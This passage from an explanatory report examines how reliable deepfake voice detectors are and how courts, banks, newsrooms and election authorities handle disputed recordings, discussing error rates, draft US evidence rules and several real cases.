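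All these recordings must match the conditions of the decision and be independent of one another. Suppose a laboratory uses 60 recordings from each of 50 speakers. If the detector tends to get all of a person's recordings right or all of them wrong, the 3,000 recordings provide little more evidence than 50 would, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 6 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The best detector in the Podonos comparison made three errors on 4,524 clips, but this does not establish a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Only half of those clips were genuine, so the upper limit is about 0.3 percent, and it applies only to people reading English aloud.

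Berisha and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot get recordings from settings such as bank calls, for legal or practical reasons. A bank can use its own recordings, subject to privacy rules. If 100 calls in a million are synthetic, a random sample of 3,000 will probably contain none. Staff would need to investigate only the calls the detector flagged, to learn whether each was a false alarm or synthetic.

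However, the upper limit is not the best estimate of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits in later decisions to be cautious may backfire. If every false-alarm rate seems equally plausible before the test, the expected rate after n recordings without an error is 1/(n + 2). About 1,040 recordings would then be enough for a likelihood ratio of 990. A bank that wants to minimize its average costs can reasonably use this estimate, together with anything else it knows about the detector.

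In court, assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate protects a defendant accused of making a fake, but it weakens the evidence of a defendant who correctly says that a recorded confession is synthetic. An expert should therefore report both the best estimate of the rate and the plausible range.

### If nobody can agree on the costs

Legal scholars have argued about the harms of wrong verdicts for more than half a century. Laudan and Saunders, in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, find that scholars still disagree about how desirable each trial outcome is, and even about the formula for weighing the outcomes. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, questions attempts to set the standard of proof for preventive sanctions by a utilitarian calculation.

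Any threshold an institution uses to call a recording fake implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, even if the institution never states it. An editor who calls a recording fake once the probability reaches 80 percent is treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. At a threshold of 99 percent, the ratio is 99. If the institution states its ratio, the people who would bear the errors can object to it before the decision is made.

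An approximate ratio is often enough. In the criminal example, people who put the ratio anywhere between 5 and 20 would require a false-alarm rate between 0.19 and 0.05 percent, so all of them would reject a detector with a rate of 1 percent. If reasonable ratios lead to different decisions, the institution should look for more evidence or choose a less drastic step, such as a call-back.

Most people find it unacceptable to convict someone in a criminal trial on a 51 percent probability of guilt, which suggests that they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* considers the objection that a judge or juror should simply look for the truth. But someone who cares only about being right treats both errors as equally bad, and so would convict at 51 percent.

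### Standards of proof are words

US courts require proof of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard the Supreme Court treated as a constitutional requirement in *In re Winship* (1970). The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* explains that judges have described this as being "firmly convinced" of guilt. Judges don't give jurors a percentage. In *Trial by Mathematics*, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that mathematical methods are much less useful in trials than their supporters think, and that they conflict with other important values even when they improve accuracy.

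Judges can still give numbers when researchers ask. In a 1982 study of federal judges, the average for proof beyond a reasonable doubt was 90.3 percent, and the 2016 survey found much the same as earlier ones. But individual judges disagree. In a study from around 1970, about a third chose 100 percent, a third chose 90 or 95, and a third chose 80. No detector or other evidence could satisfy the judges who want complete certainty.

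In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a finding of guilt in a robbery case, partly because the victim had rated her certainty about the suspect as "seven or eight" out of ten. Surveyed judges had put the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard a search for "fool's gold". The dissent had a point, because a witness's confidence is not the probability that she is right. Similarly, a detector's score of "86% fake" is not the probability that a recording is synthetic.

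A judge can use the cost rule beforehand, without giving jurors a number, to check whether a detector's test results could support the conclusion a party wants to draw. With prior odds of 1 to 99, a threshold of 80 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 400, and one of 95 percent requires about 1,900. If the detector's tests support a ratio of only 20, the judge can see that the result alone falls far short, without deciding exactly what "reasonable doubt" means.

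### Compared with the human ear

Demanding such low error rates may seem unfair when people will otherwise rely on their own hearing. In the online listening game described earlier, players called 71 percent of synthetic recordings and 36 percent of genuine ones synthetic, so a verdict of "synthetic" had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Morrison and Thompson write that people overestimate both their own and other listeners' ability to identify speakers. A juror may therefore put too much trust in a witness who recognizes a voice.

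The comparison is a good reason to use an imperfect detector when the only alternative is listening, but an institution usually has other options. Suppose the newsroom checks 1,000 disputed recordings, 300 of them synthetic, and counts each miss as 1 unit of harm and each false alarm as 20.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on listeners like those in the game | 86 | 251 | 5,106 |
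| Rely on a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate | 15 | 70 | 1,415 |
| Call every recording "unverified" | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Rely on a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate | 15 | 7 | 155 |

Relying on the detector with a 10 percent false-alarm rate does far less harm than relying on the listeners, but the newsroom would do even less harm by calling nothing fake. Only the detector with a 1 percent rate improves on that policy. A detector can therefore be more accurate than people and still not be accurate enough to act on alone.

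Jurors often have to reach a verdict after hearing the recording themselves, so they cannot easily set aside their own impressions. A detector with a tested likelihood ratio of 9.5 could help them even if it could not prove the case alone, provided the expert explains how limited that evidence is.

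## What do courts and other institutions do now when a recording is disputed?

When someone disputes a recording, American courts rely mainly on witnesses and circumstantial evidence, and no federal rule requires a technical test. The party offering the recording needs only modest evidence that it is genuine, and an unsupported claim that it is fake is rarely enough to exclude it. Federal rule-makers have drafted two rules for evidence involving AI but have adopted neither. In several well-known disputes, phone records, email accounts and confessions did more than audio analysis to establish what had happened.

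### How little it takes to authenticate a recording

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording must produce enough evidence "to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find that the recording is probably genuine, even if the judge doubts it, and the jury then decides. Rule 901(a) is much easier to satisfy than the standard for expert testimony, which requires the judge to be persuaded that the method is reliable.

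Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that meets the standard. For a voice, the evidence can be the opinion of anyone who has heard the speaker before in circumstances that connected the voice with that person. The witness needs no training, and one earlier phone call can be enough.

That example dates from a time when recognizing the speaker also established that a human had spoken. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners matched clones to the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. Even if they had recognized every genuine recording, they would have been only 1.25 times as likely to say "that's his voice" about a genuine recording as about a clone. If the other evidence put the probability of a fake at 10 percent, that identification would lower it to about 8 percent. A wife or a close colleague may do better than those listeners, who didn't know the speakers, and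 may also notice a phrase the speaker would never use, but the rule doesn't require such familiarity.

The circumstances of a recording can be stronger evidence than the voice in it. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse. The victim had received a video of someone abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it and could not trace the file's history. The victim recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough to authenticate the video under Iowa's version of Rule 901.

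The defendant also argued that the video was a copy and might not be authentic. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court rejected the argument. The ruling seems right on those facts, because a forger would have needed to know a lot about the room and the two people in it. A voice message usually contains far fewer details that a witness can check.

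### What a challenger would have to show under draft Rule 901(c)

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether a recording is AI-generated. Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated all or part of a recording must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party does so, the side offering the recording must show that it is more likely than not authentic before the judge may admit it. The challenger must normally give notice before trial so that the other side has time to respond.

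The first step protects people who offer genuine recordings from having to defend every one of them. The committee states in its explanatory note that a broad claim of "deepfake" is not enough, but it is less clear what would be. A supplier who swears that he never left a particular voice message has offered more than a general warning about AI, and courts often accept one person's sworn account as enough to support a finding. If judges did so here, almost anyone willing to testify could force an inquiry.

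The second step is stricter than present law because the judge, not just the jury, must find the recording probably genuine. The committee's reasons are that deepfakes are cheap to make and hard for jurors to detect. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice would ordinarily no longer be enough, since the witness may sincerely mistake a clone for the real speaker. The draft would therefore correct the main weakness in Rule 901's treatment of voices, but only if the challenger passed the first step.

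A detector's score could decide whether the challenger passes. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 10 percent probability that the supplier's message is fake. In the earlier invented example, one score had a likelihood ratio of 10 when the laboratory tested clean recordings, but only 1.25 when it processed them like the disputed message. The first ratio would raise the probability of a fake to about 53 percent, so a reasonable person could find that the message was fabricated, while the second would raise it only to about 12 percent. A judge who saw the score without the second test's result could order an inquiry that the evidence didn't justify.

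An unnecessary inquiry can harm the person offering the recording. That person might be a tenant or a criminal defendant who can't afford an expert, and might have only a heavily compressed copy, which detectors tend to flag wrongly. But the second step need not be hard to pass when the evidence is close. At 53 percent, modest evidence from the phone or the custody records would be enough to tip the balance back.

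The draft covers only generative AI. Genuine speech that somebody has cut and rearranged by hand might be just as misleading, but a challenger would have to rely on the ordinary rules. The committee wants advice on whether the draft should cover all AI, but even then it would not cover a splice made with ordinary editing software.

### When a party offers a detector's output without an expert

Draft Rule 901(c) would cover recordings, and a second draft, Rule 707, would cover the output of AI systems, including a detector's score. If an expert relies on a detector, Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable, as under *Daubert*. But a party might instead call an investigator who uploaded the file to a website and printed the result, "86% fake". It isn't clear that Rule 702 applies to a witness who offers no opinion and, in the committee's words, only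 "pressed the button".

Such a party could try to authenticate the evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that a process "produces an accurate result". This is a test of authenticity, so it has the same low bar as the rest of Rule 901. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that the committee does not intend judges to evaluate AI evidence this way. Rule 707 would require the party to meet the stricter standards of Rule 702 even without an expert.

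The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft rule on "machine-generated" evidence for comment in August 2025. According to the agenda for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), it held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

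In May 2026 the committee revised the draft, which now covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The party offering the system's output would have to show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Showing reliability would ordinarily require an expert, though "in exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

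The committee's note lists points for judges to consider, which resemble the requirements for forensic voice comparison. Addressing any of these points with only a detector score would be difficult.

| Point for the judge | What it would mean for a detector |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represents the population in the case | The vendor would have to disclose what speech it used, which vendors rarely do |
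| Whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances | A test on clean, read English would not be enough for a noisy call in another language |
| Whether others can reproduce or audit the output | Somebody must have kept the version that produced the score |
| Whether independent evaluators and the other side have access | A vendor could not simply refuse outside testing |
| Whether the other side knows how and why the system works | A percentage without an explanation would not be enough |

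The note also advises judges to exclude, in most cases, the output of systems that nobody can fully explain. It allows an exception if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows through validation that its error rate is low. This exception is sensible, but the note doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, so a judge would still have to ask which error matters in the case.

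Even reliable output can mislead a jury that can't question it. The note suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

The two draft rules leave a gap. Rule 707 covers AI evidence presented at trial, but a challenge under Rule 901(c) would normally come before trial, and judges deciding such preliminary questions are mostly not bound by the rules of evidence. A detector score without supporting evidence might therefore persuade a judge to open an inquiry into a recording, even though no jury could hear that score. The committee could close the gap by asking judges to consider the same validation questions at both stages.

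### Whether to wait for more cases

The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose either draft for adoption. Its main reason for not proposing the deepfake draft was that few courts had faced the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had surveyed district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges. Only 15 of the 931, or 1.6 percent, had dealt with a challenge claiming that evidence was a deepfake, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

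In testimony for a January hearing, a witness said the committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, had concluded that no reported case discussed a deepfake offered as evidence (U.S. Courts, 2026). The witness had also looked for attempts to present the conclusions of generative AI without an expert, and found none.

These figures are good evidence that deepfake disputes are rare in federal courts, but they don't measure how often parties offer fakes, because judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed. The survey also left out state judges, who hear most family disputes. ABA Journal's *ABA Techshow* describes a conference panel at which a speaker named Embry imagined a husband in a domestic assault case producing a recording of threats against him. Embry expected the judge to think the tape was "probably valid".

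The law professor Rebecca Delfino has long argued that the committee should act sooner. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she rejects the view that deepfakes are just another kind of forgery, and compares the cases so far to small waves with much larger ones behind them. Others in the article think courts are coping. ACEDS's *A Judge Just Called for 10 New Rules on AI Evidence* reports a judge's more ambitious proposal, in a journal issue that also describes AI evidence already reaching courts.

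The committee's compromise is to finish the wording of Rule 901(c) and hold it until the need is clear. This would save drafting time, but the rule would still have to go through public comment, several levels of judicial approval and a review period in Congress, which together take more than a year. If convincing fakes quickly became common, courts would have to manage without the rule for at least that long.

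Waiting seems easier to defend for Rule 901(c) than for Rule 707. Judges can already refuse to act on an unsupported claim that a recording is fake, as the Iowa court did, and can hear real evidence of fabrication. The case for Rule 707 is stronger because existing law may let a party present an untested score through a witness who knows nothing about it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

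The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. It had planned to hear from technologists and lawyers before going further. LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, says in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the October symposium is meant to decide whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

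Around the time of the meeting, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to authenticate evidence. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI. The committee's parent body, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027. The revised Rule 707 would also need a new round of public comment, so neither rule can take effect soon.

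### Louisiana, Ontario and India

A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that the evidence was false or artificially manipulated can face sanctions for offering it without saying so.

Under draft Rule 901(c), by contrast, nobody has to investigate until a challenger produces evidence. Louisiana's approach may catch fakes that the other side lacks the money or knowledge to challenge. The word "reasonable" is a weakness, because a lawyer could run a client's recording through a cheap detector, see no flag and stop there. Asking for the original phone and finding out how the client got the recording would usually be better diligence.

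Ontario is moving faster than the US federal courts. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text ready in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

India relies more on formal certificates. Its evidence law, in force since July 2024, generally requires one with an electronic record. The person responsible for the device or record signs one part, an expert signs another, and the certificate includes the file's hash. A matching hash can settle a dispute about the police's copy, but not about where the recording originally came from.

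### What settled four disputes

In January 2024, a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He said it wasn't him, but many people believed the recording, and he received threats. Baltimore County police consulted two outside experts. One found traces of AI-generated speech with background noise added afterwards, and the other concluded that the recording was several pieces joined together.

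Those opinions established that something was wrong with the recording but not who had made it. Police found that the email account that first sent it was connected to the school's athletic director, and school network records showed that he had searched for AI tools. They arrested him in April 2024, about three months after the recording appeared. A year later he entered an Alford plea to disrupting school activities, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received a four-month jail sentence. The finding that mattered most to the principal, that something was wrong with the recording, came far too late to prevent the damage.

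The New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden was easier to resolve, because the White House denied it at once and the message made little sense coming from a sitting president. Investigators traced the calls through the telephone companies that carried them. The magician who made the audio then told reporters about it, and the political consultant who had hired him admitted commissioning the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million.

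A New Hampshire jury nevertheless acquitted the consultant of all criminal charges in June 2025. Nobody at the trial disputed that the voice was synthetic, so even a perfect detector would not have helped the jury decide the case. The defense argued that the primary was not a real election, since the national party had refused to recognize it, and that the consultant had not impersonated a candidate.

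Technical analysis was much more important but less conclusive in a dispute over recordings from Manipur, a state in northeastern India. A human rights group asked India's Supreme Court to order an investigation of recordings in which the state's chief minister allegedly discussed his role in ethnic violence. The state government called them doctored. Truth Labs, a private laboratory, reported a 93 percent probability that the voice was the chief minister's. In November 2025, the court heard that a government forensic university had found signs of tampering and considered the recordings unsuitable for voice comparison.

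The two laboratories may not have contradicted each other. Truth Labs' figure of 93 percent addressed who was speaking rather than whether the recording had been edited, and a recording of a person's real voice can still have missing or rearranged words. The figure also depends on prior odds that a laboratory shouldn't choose for a court. If both laboratories had reported separate likelihood ratios for who was speaking and whether anyone had altered the speech, the judges could have seen how far they disagreed.

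In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 housing case in California, the plaintiffs offered a video of a supposed witness whose face hardly moved and whose speech was flat. The judge found, without laboratory analysis, that it was a deepfake and dismissed their case. This is one of the few known examples of a court catching synthetic evidence, but the fake was clumsy and showed a face, so we can infer little from it about how well judges would recognize a good voice clone.

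### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

In April 2023 a political opponent released two recordings in which the finance minister of Tamil Nadu, in southern India, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. The minister said both were fabricated. The news site Rest of World asked several groups of specialists to examine them. The specialists disagreed about the first clip, which was short and noisy, but found the second authentic. By then the minister had already lost the finance post.

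Lawyers have challenged recordings in court by suggesting that they might be deepfakes. The family of a driver who died in a Tesla sued the company and wanted to use recorded statements by Elon Musk about its driver-assistance software. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that the recordings were genuine, suggesting that Musk's fame made him a target for deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

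That order made the denial somewhat risky. A lawyer risks little by suggesting that a recording could be fake, but a witness who swears that it is fake may face a perjury charge if the original turns up. Courts could routinely ask for sworn statements, although these would not stop a determined liar, and some people honestly don't remember what they said years ago.

The best experiments on how often false denials work are about politicians. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. Such a claim could work by making people unsure what was true or by rallying supporters against a supposed attack. The claim raised support for the politician when people had only read about the scandal, but had little effect when they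 had seen a video.

Audio alone may fall between the two, since listeners hear the words but can't see anyone say them. The experiments did not test it, and they were run before voice cloning was widely known. In the online listening game described earlier, players called 36 percent of genuine recordings synthetic, even though no politician had encouraged them to. A denial may therefore persuade more people now, especially if the recording is noisy.

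Existing rules give judges some control over unsupported claims that evidence is fake. The advisory committee cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge overturned a verdict for the defense after the defense lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". No rule can prevent jurors from having private doubts.

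### Banks, newsrooms and election authorities

Outside court, institutions can act on a detector's result without a judge screening it first. In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, issued an alert advising American banks to treat signs of a deepfake as a reason to investigate. The alert mainly covers deepfakes used to get past identity checks. It lists detection software, metadata and searches for earlier copies as ways to examine a suspicious image or document. It also warns that no single red flag proves fraud, and recommends stronger authentication and live checks. This advice supports calling a customer back much better than it supports automatically freezing an account.

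The fact-checking of the Tamil Nadu recordings is a good model for newsrooms. Rest of World consulted several groups instead of relying on one score, and it judged each clip separately, concluding that one was probably genuine and that nobody could tell whether the other was. But the process took about three months, which would be too slow for a newsroom that received a recording two days before an election.

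New Hampshire's attorney general had about that much time in January 2024. The day after the robocalls, his office announced that the message "appears to be artificially generated based on initial indications" and told voters to disregard it. That advice would have been correct whoever recorded the message, so it didn't depend on a detector being right. Election authorities can often correct a false claim about when, where or whether to vote without first deciding if the voice is real. They can't do this when a recording seems to catch a candidate in a private conversation, as in Slovakia.
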